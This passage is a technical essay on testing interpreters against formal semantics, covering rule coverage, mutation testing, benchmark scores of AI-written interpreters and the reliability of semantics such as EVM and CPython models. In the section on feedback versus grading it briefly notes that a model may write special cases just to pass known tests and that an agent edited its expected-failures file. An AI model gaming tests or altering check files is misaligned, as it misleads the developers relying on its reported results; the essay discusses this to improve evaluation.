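Gas charges in the EVM also have side conditions. According to Ma and colleagues, the `BALANCE` instruction uses 100 units of gas if the transaction has already accessed the account and 2,600 if it hasn't. A test that runs `BALANCE` only once therefore covers the instruction but checks only one of the two charges.

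SpecTec translates the execution rules into step-by-step algorithms. Youn and colleagues count how many of these steps the tests reach, which is a finer measure than counting whole rules. For the full 3.0 draft, the official suite reached 2,097 of 2,876 steps, and the tests that WEST generated for V8 reached 2,071. Neither set of tests could reach every step, because some belong to functions that only the validation rules use.

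WEST's generated tests came impressively close to the coverage of the official suite, which experts had built over years. They also found new bugs in engines whose developers presumably already run that suite, so two test sets can have almost the same coverage and still expose different errors.

### Coverage of the interpreter's code

Many testers measure how much of the interpreter's own code their tests execute, but this can't reveal missing code. Program A and a division by zero together execute every line of the faulty Go interpreter, because the overflow check it needs isn't there. Rule coverage would show that no test had used (div-ov).

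Rule coverage has the opposite weakness, because an interpreter can contain special code for situations that the semantics treats alike. Zhou and colleagues report that WAMR could give a wrong result for `local.set`, which stores a value in a variable, inside certain kinds of control flow. A test of `local.set` in a plain function covers the rule without running the faulty code. The two measures reveal different gaps, so it makes sense to collect both, which a tester can do with standard tools and without reading the interpreter's code.

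Test programs that cover more code don't necessarily find more bugs. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, WADIFF covered 25.4% of the branches in one mode of WAMR and found 6 bugs across the runtimes, while Wasm-smith covered 21.0% and found 15.

### When two rules meet

Even a test set that covers every rule can miss an error that needs two rules together. LWDIFF found one in WAMR's fast interpreter mode. The program enters the `else` branch of a conditional with 8 and 1 on the stack and runs two instructions there:

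```
                        correct stack
enter the else branch   8, 1
i32.eqz                 8, 0      (1 is not zero, so the answer is 0)
drop                    8
```

The program should return 8, but WAMR returned 0, because it failed to remove the top value.

Suppose a test set has one program that takes an `else` branch and returns a constant, and another that uses `i32.eqz` and `drop` outside any branch. Together they cover all the rules involved, but an interpreter with this error could pass both, because only a program that drops a value inside the branch would expose it.

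A tester could try to cover every ordered pair of LWDIFF's 424 instructions, since 179,776 pairs are manageable. But the WAMR example involves three instructions, counting the conditional, and there are about 76 million ordered triples. Covering every combination soon becomes impossible, so random generation is still useful after a test set has covered all the rules.

### Planting errors to test the tests

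Coverage measures what the tests run. It doesn't measure whether they would notice a mistake. Mutation testing does this by planting known errors in a correct interpreter and counting how many the tests find. (WASMaker mutates the test programs, whereas mutation testing changes the interpreter.)

For the toy machine, an engineer could take a correct interpreter and make six copies, each with one planted error:

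| Planted error | A test that finds it |
|---|---|
| `add` subtracts | Program A |
| `div` swaps its operands | Program A |
| No check for zero | 1 / 0 |
| No check for overflow | Program B |
| Traps on every division by −1 | 6 / −1 |
| Traps on every division of −2³¹ | −2³¹ / 2 |

Program A, program B and 1 / 0 cover all five rules but reveal only four of the six errors. Adding the last two divisions reveals the remaining two errors.

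Some changes make no difference to behaviour, so they should not count against the tests. For example, if the engineer swaps the order of the zero check and the overflow check, every program still gives the same result, because no divisor is both 0 and −1. In a large interpreter, someone may have to work out by hand whether an undetected change is harmless or the tests are too weak.

The method needs a correct interpreter to start from, and a verified one would work. With K or SpecTec, the engineer could instead alter one rule, generate an interpreter from the altered definition, and use the original definition as the oracle. The oracle has to run each test program only once, however many errors the engineer plants, so even a slow semantics is usable.

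Planted errors also test the harness. If an engineer makes an interpreter write to the wrong memory address and no test fails, the programs may never read that address, or the harness may not be comparing memory. A planted error would also have exposed the unfinished error check in Wasmtime's link to its oracle, because an interpreter that reported the wrong kind of trap would still have passed.

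A high score shows only that the tests find errors like the planted ones. Automatic tools usually plant small slips, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, but a language model may misunderstand a whole paragraph of the specification. It is also worth planting some errors copied from real bugs, such as comparing only the lower 32 bits of two numbers or failing to drop a value inside an `else` branch.

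## How well do AI-written interpreters do on such tests?

Reported scores for AI-written interpreters range from under 4% to 100% of tests passed. Most come from the people who built the interpreters, and the rest from benchmarks in which models had to copy an existing program. None of these developers or researchers reports using a formal semantics as the oracle, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how a generated interpreter would do against one.

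Five projects cover most of the range. *erlang_wasm* is a WebAssembly runtime written in Erlang. Gojiscript, built by Ian Grunert, is a JavaScript interpreter written in Go. *I Don't Know Rust. My AI Is Rewriting PHP in It Anyway* (ekinertac, 2026) describes Phargo, a PHP interpreter. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andreas Kling on moving part of LibJS, the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine, from C++ to Rust. *An x86-64 backend for raven-uxn* (Keeter, 2026) describes how a model wrote a faster version of Keeter's interpreter for uxn, a small fictional processor.

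| Project | AI used | Size | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| erlang_wasm | GPT 5.6, Claude Opus 5, Fable | not stated | Designed the architecture and set the correctness criteria | All 64,774 core assertions in the official suite |
| Gojiscript | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58,000 lines | Reviewed plans and code | 43,895 of 45,087 chosen tests |
| Phargo | Claude | not stated | Chose targets, without being able to judge the code | 3,844 of 22,037 tests |
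| LibJS port | Claude Code, Codex | 25,000 lines | Directed the work with hundreds of small prompts | Output identical to the C++ version's |
| uxn backend | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 2,000 lines to translate | Gave only high-level advice on the first draft | No difference in a final 60 seconds of fuzzing |

All the results in the last column are the builders' own.

### Scores on conformance suites

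erlang_wasm is the Erlang runtime whose harness once recorded skipped values as passes. Its README gives a lower total than the 65,481 assertions on the project's conformance page, presumably because the two describe different versions. The models did much of the implementation and generated tests, while people decided what correct behaviour was. Besides running the official suite, the developers tried the runtime on the output of real compilers and compared it with established runtimes where they could.

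The perfect score is impressive because erlang_wasm supports garbage collection, exceptions and threads, and none of the projects described earlier documents a verified interpreter for these features. But the developers had the official suite throughout development, and a perfect score on it was an obvious goal.

Grunert's interpreter has at least three possible scores, depending on which tests are counted. He tested it on test262, the official JavaScript conformance suite, which contained 52,861 test files. He left out 7,774 because they test either features he had not attempted, such as a newer interface for dates, or a version of Unicode that Go did not yet support. The interpreter's failures on the remaining tests include 728 that QuickJS, an established JavaScript engine, also fails.

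| Way of counting | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All test files | 43,895 / 52,861 | 83.0% |
| Only the tests he targeted | 43,895 / 45,087 | 97.4% |
| The same tests, with the 728 shared failures counted as passes | 44,623 / 45,087 | 99.0% |

The 97.4% figure best describes how well the interpreter does what Grunert intended. The 99.0% figure measures how close it comes to QuickJS, which is useful to him but counts some wrong answers as right. The model also didn't write all of the tested code. Regular expressions run on a C library taken from QuickJS, and an agent that tried to replace it made little progress.

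Phargo's score, reported on 5 July 2026, is lower than these, at 17.4%. Its developer, ekinertac, puts the realistic maximum at 40% to 45%, since the rest of PHP's suite tests extensions that Phargo leaves out on purpose. By that estimate, Phargo passes roughly 39% to 44% of the tests it could pass. The developer doesn't know Rust, the language Phargo is written in. The model looks for the largest group of failures with a common cause, writes a fix and reruns the suite, and ekinertac tells it to continue if the score has gone up.

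The suite exposed several features that Phargo accepted but did not carry out. `clone`, which should copy an object, returned nothing. `unset` left the array entry it should have removed, and `catch (\Throwable)`, which should catch every error, caught none. A demonstration that never used the results of these features could have looked perfect. One fault can also fail many tests, so the percentage of tests passed doesn't measure how much of the language works. PHP's immutable date objects depend on `clone`, for example, so every test that used them failed, and fixing `clone` could make many tests pass at once.

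For weeks, the score was also too low because the test files had Windows line endings. PHP's own test runner converts these before comparing output, but Phargo's harness did not, so Phargo failed nearly every test with more than one line of output. A one-line correction turned hundreds of failures into passes without any change to the interpreter.

Even with this score, Phargo can install WordPress, the website software, and display its front page and administration pages. It produces the front page in 7.1 seconds, compared with 126 milliseconds for ordinary PHP. Rare features make up far more of a conformance suite than of most programs, so an interpreter can fail most of the suite and still run a large application. Displaying these pages doesn't show that WordPress runs correctly on other pages. During the installation, a missing option in one text-splitting function had corrupted the database.

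### Agreement with existing implementations

Kling ported only the front end of LibJS, which translates JavaScript into bytecode, a compact list of instructions that the rest of the engine runs. His test was unusually strict because the Rust version had to produce syntax trees and bytecode identical to the C++ version's, byte for byte. Different bytecode often gives the same final result, so comparing only results would have missed many differences that this test caught. According to Kling, the port took about two weeks and caused no regressions.

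An exact copy also preserves any mistakes in the C++ front end, so this comparison can't reveal them. Running test262 can expose some of them, because people wrote its expected results from the language standard.

Keeter already had a uxn interpreter in Rust and a faster one in ARM64 assembly, the low-level language of one processor family. In early 2026 he had Claude translate the assembly version for x86-64, another processor family. The model first got the code to compile, then fixed failing unit tests one instruction at a time. Next it ran a fuzzer, which generated uxn programs and compared the new version with the Rust one, and debugged each difference. When the fuzzer stopped finding differences, the model ran it for longer, and Keeter accepted the result after 60 seconds without one. The work cost about $29 and took 15 to 20 minutes of his time.

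Keeter thinks the tests and the existing assembly code made the task easier. A model that starts from a language standard has no such code to translate, so this success is weaker evidence of how well a model can write an interpreter from scratch.

A later bug shows that a minute of fuzzing without a mismatch is weak evidence of correctness. While tidying the code himself, Keeter introduced an error that made a store instruction write outside the virtual machine's memory. The fuzzer found one program that triggered the error, then ran for hours without finding another. Even on that program, comparing the two versions showed no difference, because the instruction should have written a 0 to a location that already contained 0. A separate tool that checks for invalid memory use reported the problem.

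Testing against a formal semantics of uxn would probably have missed this bug too, because the semantics would define the contents of uxn's memory, which were correct, but not the host computer's memory around it. Anyone grading an interpreter written in an unsafe language such as assembly or C should run it under a memory checker as well as comparing results.

### Benchmarks with hidden tests

In ProgramBench and MirrorCode, outside researchers grade the models' work, so the results don't rely on the builders' own figures. In both benchmarks, a model gets an existing program and its documentation, and has to write a replacement. The model can run the program as it works but can't read its source code. The program serves as the oracle, and the researchers grade the replacement against its output.

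*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 programs in May 2026. A coding agent had written 248,853 tests by running the original programs, and the models saw none of them. No model passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with the research organization METR, includes 25 programs and lets models see some of the tests. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026), Opus 4.7 fully solved 56% of the tasks. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All the tested models reliably solved the small tasks, but none solved a large one. The programs include interpreters, but these overall rates do not measure performance on interpreters separately.

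Opus 4.7 scored 0% on one benchmark and 56% on the other, although both count a task as solved only if every test passes. The programs and resources differ. ProgramBench allowed six hours and 1,000 steps, and Opus 4.7's runs cost $3.81 on average. On MirrorCode, its work on gotree, a bioinformatics program, took 14 hours and cost $251. One of the largest MirrorCode tasks ran for 19 days.

The time limit doesn't explain most of ProgramBench's failures, though, because the models submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs. They had the original program as an oracle throughout, and could have written a fuzzer to compare their code with it. Keeter's model did this, but he had told it how to run the comparison. The four models that Yang and colleagues studied in detail spent about a quarter to a third of their actions examining the original program, then stopped with errors remaining. GPT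 5.4 typically stopped after 17 commands.

ProgramBench's targets include several interpreters. The project's website listed these best scores by any of the nine models in May 2026:

| Target | What it runs | Tests | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nsh | Shell commands | 1,963 | 83.7% |
| Hush | A shell language based on Lua | 1,201 | 83.3% |
| LuaJIT | Lua, with a compiler for speed | 2,967 | 71.5% |
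| Lua | Lua | 1,338 | 43.1% |
| PHP | PHP | 14,288 | 4.8% |
| QuickJS | JavaScript | 3,034 | 3.6% |

The best scores for LuaJIT and Lua differ by 28 percentage points, although both run versions of the same language. The difference probably has more to do with which features and command-line options each set of tests uses than with LuaJIT's compiler. The compiler makes LuaJIT the harder program to write, but a simple interpreter can pass the tests because they don't measure speed.

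The QuickJS result is an even less clear measure of what models can do. Opus 4.6, one of the nine models, also wrote Grunert's JavaScript interpreter, which passes 97.4% of its chosen tests. Grunert gave it two months, a public conformance suite and regular human review. His tests also checked JavaScript itself, while ProgramBench checked the behaviour of one command-line program. A low ProgramBench score is good evidence that a model can't yet copy such a program unaided in a few hours, but it doesn't rule out that a model could help build a nearly complete interpreter under better conditions.

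*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* objects that engineers normally get feedback from tests, and that nobody has measured how people would do on the same tasks. Without that measurement, it is hard to tell whether the 0% comes from weak models or unusually strict tasks. The models in both benchmarks are also no longer the newest, as the list of models behind erlang_wasm shows.

### Why most tests can pass while the task fails

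Models that fail a MirrorCode task typically still pass at least 90% of its tests, The Decoder reports. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case of a command that changes dates. The task therefore doesn't strictly count as solved, although Epoch AI considers them nearly perfect.

Requiring every test to pass is very demanding when there are many tests. If an interpreter had a 99% chance of passing each of 1,000 independent tests, its chance of passing all of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Real tests aren't independent, since one faulty feature often causes several failures. This makes the true chance higher, but it can still be small.

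Most tests also exercise the same common features. Suppose a suite for the toy machine has 990 programs that add and divide ordinary numbers and 10 that should trap. An interpreter that got the arithmetic right but handled no traps would score 99%. Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed does not reliably indicate how much of a program works, and that a single failure can point to a fundamental flaw. Duplicate tests make this worse by counting the same behaviour several times. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a company's revised set of 50 tasks, adds steps to remove duplicates.

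An interpreter may fail some tests even where it implements the language correctly. MirrorCode compares everything a program prints, including error messages, character by character. An interpreter that correctly reports division by zero but words the message differently fails the test. If the original program has a bug, the copy has to reproduce it. An executable semantics usually doesn't specify the wording of messages, so an interpreter might do better when tested against a semantics than against an existing program.

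Large languages can instead produce very low scores. Even a short PHP test may need several built-in functions before it prints anything, and one missing function fails the whole test. This may partly explain the 4.8% above.

### Using an oracle for feedback and for a grade

An oracle can provide feedback while a model is writing an interpreter, since the model can change the code when a test fails. It can also be used to grade the finished code. Grunert, ekinertac and the erlang_wasm developers used their suites for feedback and then reported scores on the same suites. Using a suite for feedback is a sensible way to build an interpreter, but the score on that suite then overstates how often the interpreter is right on new programs.

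This happens even if the model repairs every fault properly. In an invented example, a new interpreter has 20 errors. Each affects one random program in 2,000, and no program triggers two of them, so the interpreter fails 1% of random programs. The model receives 1,000 random programs as feedback and fixes every error they expose. The chance that a particular error escapes is:

```
(1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61
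```

About 12 of the 20 errors remain. The interpreter now passes all 1,000 feedback programs but still fails 12 in every 2,000 new ones. The repairs raised its accuracy on new programs from 99% to 99.4%. Its score on the feedback programs rose to 100% because the model had removed exactly the errors that those programs could reveal.

The gap widens if a repair makes the tests pass but gets the language wrong, as with the toy interpreter's trap on every division by −1, or if a model writes special cases just to pass known tests. A model can also damage the record of its own results. Grunert kept a file of expected failures so that the harness could detect new ones, but the agent occasionally edited the file by mistake. He suggests storing it where the agent can't change it.

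Extending a test set can expose bugs that the earlier tests missed. *Spec compliance*, the documentation of a WebAssembly interpreter in Scala, records an example, though it doesn't state whether AI wrote the code. The developer ran part of the official suite and then added more of it in eight rounds, finding thirteen bugs in all. In one, the interpreter stored the memory offset 4,294,967,295 as −1, so a read that should have trapped returned data from near the start of memory.

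MirrorCode separates feedback from grading. The model can call a tool that scores its code on the visible tests, but it can't access the hidden tests, which make up 34% of the total on average, until the end. Epoch AI does the final scoring in a separate environment without the original program, so a submission can't call that program. If a developer reported the hidden failures to the model and asked for another attempt, those tests would become feedback too.

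Fuzzing can generate new programs on every run, so Keeter's final minute of fuzzing gave some evidence of how the interpreter handles programs the model had not yet seen. But he stopped once a run was clean, so a fair evaluation would need one more run of a length fixed in advance.

Models can pass hidden tests partly by remembering existing code. The target programs in MirrorCode are mostly public, so the models have probably seen some of their source code in training. Epoch AI found that models solved some programs that showed no sign of memorization and failed others that did, but it can't rule out that memorization affected the results. Someone who only wants a correct WebAssembly interpreter can mostly ignore this, but it matters a great deal for predicting how the same model would do on a newly designed language, which has no existing interpreter to remember.

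### What a direct test for WebAssembly would look like

WebAssembly is probably the easiest language for a direct test against a formal semantics, because WasmRef-Isabelle is both fast and verified for version 1.0 and vector instructions. An evaluation could run like this:

```
1  Give the model the text of the standard and the official test suite.
   Keep WasmRef-Isabelle and the program generator out of its reach.
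2  Let the model work until it submits an interpreter. Allow no later changes.
3  Choose a new random seed and generate the test programs.
4  Run every program on the interpreter and on WasmRef-Isabelle.
5  Compare returned values, traps, final memories and global variables,
   accepting any result that the standard allows.
6  Publish the counts of agreements, permitted differences, refusals,
   wrong answers and programs without a verdict.
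```

The official suite provides feedback in step 1, so the score on it would not count toward the grade. The programs in step 3 could come from wasm-smith, with boundary values added, and from a smaller set built to reach every rule and side condition of the semantics. WasmRef-Isabelle is fast enough to run 3 million programs. If an interpreter had no failures on 3 million programs from the generator, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for such programs would be about one in a million.

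The evaluators should run an established human-written interpreter, such as Wasmi, through the same harness to supply the comparison that ProgramBench lacks. If Wasmi diverged on 2 programs and the generated interpreter on 40, readers could judge the 40 against the 2. The evaluators should also have the model write several interpreters in separate attempts, because any one may be unusually good or bad.

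A second group of attempts could use WasmRef-Isabelle for feedback, in a loop like Keeter's. The evaluators would grade both groups on the same unseen programs. The difference in their scores would show how much a formal semantics helps a model write a correct interpreter, beyond what the official suite provides. For a fair comparison, both groups would need the same budget, since a model that fuzzes its code also takes more time.

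A simpler version could start with erlang_wasm, an existing project that reads ordinary WebAssembly files and implements all the features WasmRef-Isabelle covers. The evaluators would mainly need to write a harness. They would have to restrict the generator to those features and leave the runtime's garbage collection, exceptions and threads untested. Since the runtime already passes the official suite, any divergence would be an error the suite missed, unless it came from a bug in the harness or the oracle.

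## What if the semantics itself is wrong?

The toy machine's semantics had a rule, (div-ov), for dividing the lowest integer by −1, and the Go interpreter had no matching check. Suppose the person who wrote the semantics had forgotten that rule too and had let (div) return the wrapped result. The Go interpreter would then agree with the semantics on every program, while a correct interpreter would diverge on program B and lose marks for it. A divergence only shows that two definitions of a language disagree. Someone still has to find out which one is wrong, or whether the fault lies somewhere else:

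| Fault | Example on the toy machine | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the formal rules | (div-ov) is missing | Compare the rule with the standard |
| Ambiguous standard | The description says only that `div` "rounds" | Ask the people who maintain the standard |
| Outdated standard or wrong version | In an older edition, division by zero returned 0 | Compare the version settings on both sides |
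| Fault in the tool that runs the rules | The tool computes `trunc` wrongly for negative numbers | Work through the rules by hand, or use another tool |
| Fault in the harness | The harness passes the operands in the wrong order | Inspect what each side received |
| Interpreter error | The overflow check is missing | Rule out the others first |

Versions are the easiest thing to check, so it makes sense to check them first. Faults in the tools are rarer, but even proof assistants have them. The blog post *who watches the watchers* describes an overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that compiled Lean programs rely on. A 156-byte ZIP file that declared an enormous size could make a program read far more data than its 23-byte buffer could hold. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a different bug, which let Lean 4.33.1 mark a bogus proof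 as checked. Ordinary test programs would hardly ever trigger either bug, so an error in the rules is a much more likely explanation for a strange verdict.

### How a semantics earns trust

*Conformance Testing of Formal Semantics using Grammar-based Fuzzing* (Marmsoler and Brucker, 2022) cites Blazy and Leroy's list of five ways to validate a semantics. People can review the semantics by hand, prove general properties of it, connect it by verified translation to a semantics they already trust, test it, or compare it with an equivalent second version.

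Proofs of general properties can miss simple mistakes. The toy semantics without (div-ov) is still deterministic and its valid programs never get stuck, so the usual theorems would hold. To notice the mistake, someone has to compare the semantics with something outside it, such as a test with a known answer. An executable semantics makes this easy because it can run the same conformance suite as any interpreter.

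### Three models of the Ethereum machine

KEVM and three newer models have all been tested by their developers on Ethereum's official suite. Of the newer models, Nethermind's EVMYulLean and *Jaune* are written in Lean, and the one Card and Marmsoler describe in *Isabelle/EVM* is written in Isabelle.

| Model | Ethereum versions | Passed | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMYulLean | Cancun | 22,330 of 22,332 (99.99%) | Tests |
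| Jaune | Prague, Osaka and two later adjustments | 34,005 of 34,005 (100%) | Test cases |
| Isabelle/EVM | Shanghai and Cancun | 1,966 of 2,669 (74%) | Test files |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the results come from different tests, counted in different ways. Card and Marmsoler also report 25,000 test cases for Isabelle/EVM, but this is the size of the suite, not the number of tests passed. The suite has 25,871 tests in 2,793 files, and 124 files were malformed or timed out.

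At least 440 of Isabelle/EVM's 703 failures occur because it doesn't include precompiled contracts, the built-in routines Ethereum provides for some computationally heavy operations, mostly cryptographic ones. The other failures, at most 263, involve creating contracts or calls between contracts. Card and Marmsoler found these hard to diagnose because their tool compares only the final state with the expected one, which gives little idea of where a run went wrong. For now, an engineer using Isabelle/EVM as an oracle should probably leave out programs that use any of these features.

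EVMYulLean failed only two tests. Nethermind describes their expected behavior as unclear and "potentially non-deterministic", and has opened pull requests to clarify it. The EVM is supposed to be deterministic, so if a test has two possible results, the fault is in the test or in Ethereum's rules, and EVMYulLean may be correct.

Still, the 99.99% is weaker evidence than it looks. Nethermind's team began with the Yellow Paper, the EVM's written specification. When a test contradicted it, they changed the model to pass the test, and consulted KEVM if the right change wasn't obvious. For example, the tests required the model to deduct gas for extra memory first and then compute the rest of an instruction's gas fee from what remained, which differs from the Yellow Paper. This is a sensible way to model Ethereum as it runs in practice, but because the team used the suite for feedback, the score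 is weaker evidence of how the model handles new programs. The same is true for an AI-written interpreter developed with feedback from its test suite. And where the team relied on KEVM to settle a question, later agreement between KEVM and EVMYulLean adds almost no evidence that the answer is right.

Jaune is similarly connected to its tests. Its developer first worked from the Yellow Paper, then rebuilt the model on Ethereum's official Python specification. The current tests come from the same project as that specification, so a mistake in the specification could appear both in Jaune and in the expected results.

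An older, frozen test suite gives some independent evidence. Jaune passes 2,978 of its 2,983 files, and its developer attributes none of the five failures to Jaune. Two files contain no tests for any version Jaune supports, and the harness counts them as failures instead of recording an empty pass. The other three contain blocks with more than one fault. Any correct client must reject these blocks, but the tests also require a particular error, and the error a client reports depends on which fault it checks for first. The expected errors follow the order used by evmone, another EVM implementation. The Python specification checks in a different order and reports the same errors as Jaune.

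A high score may also not cover every part of a semantics. EVMYulLean runs precompiled contracts using outside Python or C code, so tests of those contracts check that code, not a formal definition. Isabelle/EVM similarly leaves Ethereum's hash function abstract in its rules and uses a Haskell library to compute it. EVMYulLean also defines Yul, an intermediate language for compiling Ethereum programs. Yul had no official conformance suite, so Nethermind wrote a small one, and the 99.99% score doesn't apply to Yul. The Yul model ignores gas and leaves out several instructions.

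### Fuzzing a semantics of Solidity

Marmsoler and Brucker fuzzed their own semantics, an Isabelle definition of part of Solidity 0.5.16, against the real compiler instead of relying on a fixed test suite. Entrants in Spec Hunt test solidity-lean in much the same way.

Their fuzzer writes random programs from a grammar. An ordinary grammar would produce mostly ill-typed programs, so they generated a grammar with the types built in, which came to more than 35,000 lines. For each program, the framework chooses random starting values, runs the semantics, and writes the final values into a contract as assertions. A local test blockchain then runs the compiled contract, and a failed assertion reveals a divergence from the semantics.

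This exposed more than 30 faults in the semantics. One affected signed integer variables with no starting value. Solidity sets them to 0, but the semantics set them to their size in bits, so an `int128` would have started at 128. Another affected array assignment. Depending on how a program declares `b`, the assignment `b = a` either copies the array or makes `b` a second name for it, so that changing `b` also changes `a`. The semantics always made a copy. An AI-written interpreter that handled these cases correctly would have failed tests based on this version.

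After the repairs, the semantics passed more than 10,000 tests over several days. The tests ran 121 of its 123 definitions but only 186 of the 524 alternatives within them, mainly because the fuzzer never generates ill-typed programs, so the error cases don't run. The results are good evidence that the repaired semantics handles well-formed programs correctly, but no evidence that it rejects ill-formed ones.

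### Testing a model of GraalVM

GraalVM, a compiler for Java and other languages, turns a program into a graph and then rewrites the graph to make the program faster. Nobody had formally defined what these graphs mean, so Utting, Webb and Hayes built a model of them in Isabelle and tested it against the compiler (*Differential Testing of a Verification Framework for Compiler Optimizations (Experience Paper)*, 2023).

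They began with integer arithmetic, trying nine boundary values for each operand, which gave 81 pairs for most operators. One of the failures was the division from program B. In Java, as on RISC-V, the result wraps round to −2³¹, but an early version of the model used unbounded integers, which never wrap.

They then translated the compiler's own unit tests into Isabelle. At first, 97% of the translated tests with true-or-false results failed because GraalVM represents these results sometimes with 1 bit and sometimes with 32. They fixed the mismatch by changing the translator, not the semantic rules. When a semantics fails nearly every test of one kind, the code that connects it to the tests is a good place to look first.

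The model now passes 2,538 of 2,544 translated tests. The other six involve method calls whose target is known only at run time, which the model doesn't support. The translator also skips tests that use other unsupported features, such as floating-point numbers, so the 99.76% pass rate covers only part of the language.

The model of one optimization had an off-by-one error in how it updated the range of values a variable could have. None of the compiler's existing tests caught the error, because in each of them the model could justify the same optimization from other information. Someone eventually found it by reading the definition. Utting and colleagues then wrote a test that isolated this case. The corrected model optimized the program, but GraalVM didn't. Checking the model had thus revealed an optimization that the compiler was missing, although the compiler's output was still correct.

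### Copying CPython

The most ambitious of these projects covers CPython, the program that runs most Python code. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, published on 9 November 2026, describe how agents using Claude Opus 5.5 copied it into Lean one function at a time:

1. An agent rewrites the function in Lean, following the original line by line.
2. It runs the copy and real Python on at least 50,000 difficult inputs and corrects the copy wherever they disagree.
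3. It states something that should always be true of the function and proves it, or proves that it is false.
4. A second agent reviews the work and tries to break it.

The agents wrote 613,318 lines of Lean. By publication, 4,071 functions had passed review, and the accepted work covered 16% of CPython 3.15.2. The project also produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory when it runs ordinary Python code.

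A faithful copy has the same bugs as the original, so it may seem odd that copying can reveal them. They come to light in step 3. Suppose an agent copied the faulty Go interpreter into Lean. The copy would agree with the Go version on every test, including program B. The agent would then try to prove this statement:

```
for every a, and every b other than 0:
running "const a, const b, div" returns the exact quotient a/b without its fraction
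```

The statement is true for every pair except −2³¹ and −1, where the exact quotient is 2³¹ but the copy returns −2³¹. The agent can't complete the proof because it has to cover this pair, which random tests would probably miss. The pair is then a test to run on the real interpreter.

This works only if the statement is strong enough. At first the agents proved at least one thing about every function, but fewer than half of the functions checked in a review passed. The proofs were valid but often proved very little. For example, "If this function returns a number, the number is at least zero" is also true of a function that always crashes. Reviewers began asking whether a broken version of the function could satisfy the same statement. In one file, they accepted none of the 142 functions in the first review and 135 by the fifth.

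The copy can also be wrong. In the copy of Python's JSON encoder, memory requests always succeeded, which led to a valid proof of something false about real Python. To catch such cases, Andrews and Zhang also run every accepted statement against Python itself.

Even a perfect copy would be a poor independent standard for Python. The language has a reference manual but no precise written definition, and the copy records what one version of CPython does. Comparing an AI-written interpreter with the copy would be much the same as comparing it with CPython, bugs included. If CPython corrupts its memory on some program, a correct interpreter should not match it. The proved statements would be more useful for grading. For example, any correct Python interpreter has to return the right length for a `range`, whatever its implementation.

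### When AI writes the semantics

The agents copying CPython could check every function against real Python. *evm.asm* shows what can happen without such a check. It is an experimental Lean project for building Ethereum software directly from RISC-V instructions and proving it correct. One of its theorems shows that 17 instructions correctly compute the EVM's `AND` of two 256-bit numbers.

The project's documentation warns that its rules for the RISC-V instructions are "vibe-generated" and that nobody has validated them against the official specification. "Vibe-generated" usually means that AI wrote them and nobody checked them closely. If one of the rules were wrong, Lean would still accept the theorem, and the 17 instructions could give a different result on a real processor.

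The same documentation describes proofs that link these rules to RISC-V's official formal model. The two passages conflict, probably because the warning is older. If the proofs cover all the rules in use, they are better than any amount of testing, because they apply to every input.

The project has no such link for its specification of the program that checks Ethereum blocks. Its developers ported the official Python code to Lean themselves, and they call it "circular" to justify the project's correctness with that port, since a proof that relies on the port can't reveal a mistake in it. They are asking for a specification from outside the project. It should list the allowed outputs for every input, always including the official Python program's output, and allow exactly one output wherever an official test exists.

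Talos, a WebAssembly interpreter in Lean from the company Cajal, also lacks a link to the official rules, though Cajal doesn't present it as AI-written. Its users prove facts about compiled programs by reasoning about how Talos runs them. The interpreter is part of the trusted base because, if it mishandled an instruction, they could prove something about a program that is false on every real engine. mfornet writes in *Talos* that the team will prove the interpreter correct once SpecTec can generate the official WebAssembly rules in Lean, which would remove it from the trusted base. At launch, passing WebAssembly's official test suite was still on the roadmap. Until Talos at least passes that suite, a disagreement with it is weak evidence against another interpreter.

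### When one model writes both sides

Suppose the toy machine's description says that `div` "rounds to a whole number", and its designers meant that it drops the fraction. An engineer asks a model for an interpreter and then, in a separate session, for an executable semantics. Both times the model takes the sentence to mean rounding down:

| Program A | Correct | Interpreter | Semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
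| −7 divided by 2 | −3 | −4 | −4 |
| After adding 20 | 17 | 16 | 16 |

The interpreter and the semantics agree on program A and on every other program. Running more tests only adds to the agreement.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a description has 20 ambiguous sentences, and the model has a 5% chance of misreading each one in each session, always in the same way. On average, the interpreter then contains one misreading. If the sessions are independent, the semantics repeats a given misreading 5% of the time, while the other column assumes it does so 80% of the time.

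| Average number of sentences | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Misread on one side only, so tests can find a divergence | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Misread on both sides, so the two agree | 0.05 | 0.8 |

The correlated pair would look better, with about a fifth as many divergences, but it would hide 16 times as many errors.

Nobody seems to have measured how often interpreters and semantics fail together. For human programmers, the evidence goes back to a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programmers separately wrote versions of the same program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that 24 of the versions had failures, and that they failed together far more often than chance would predict. Most of the shared failures came from a few kinds of fault, chiefly in particular geometric calculations that the specification required.

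For language models, most of the evidence is indirect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share errors on multiple-choice questions, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Forecasts may exaggerate the problem, because two forecasters who answer 50% to every question make identical errors without misunderstanding anything. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that earlier studies of generated code covered correctness, diversity and quality, none of which shows whether separate versions fail independently.

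Having another company's model write the semantics probably helps somewhat, but both models would still read the same ambiguous sentence. A semantics that people wrote and tested before the interpreter existed is safer.

### Letting several engines arbitrate

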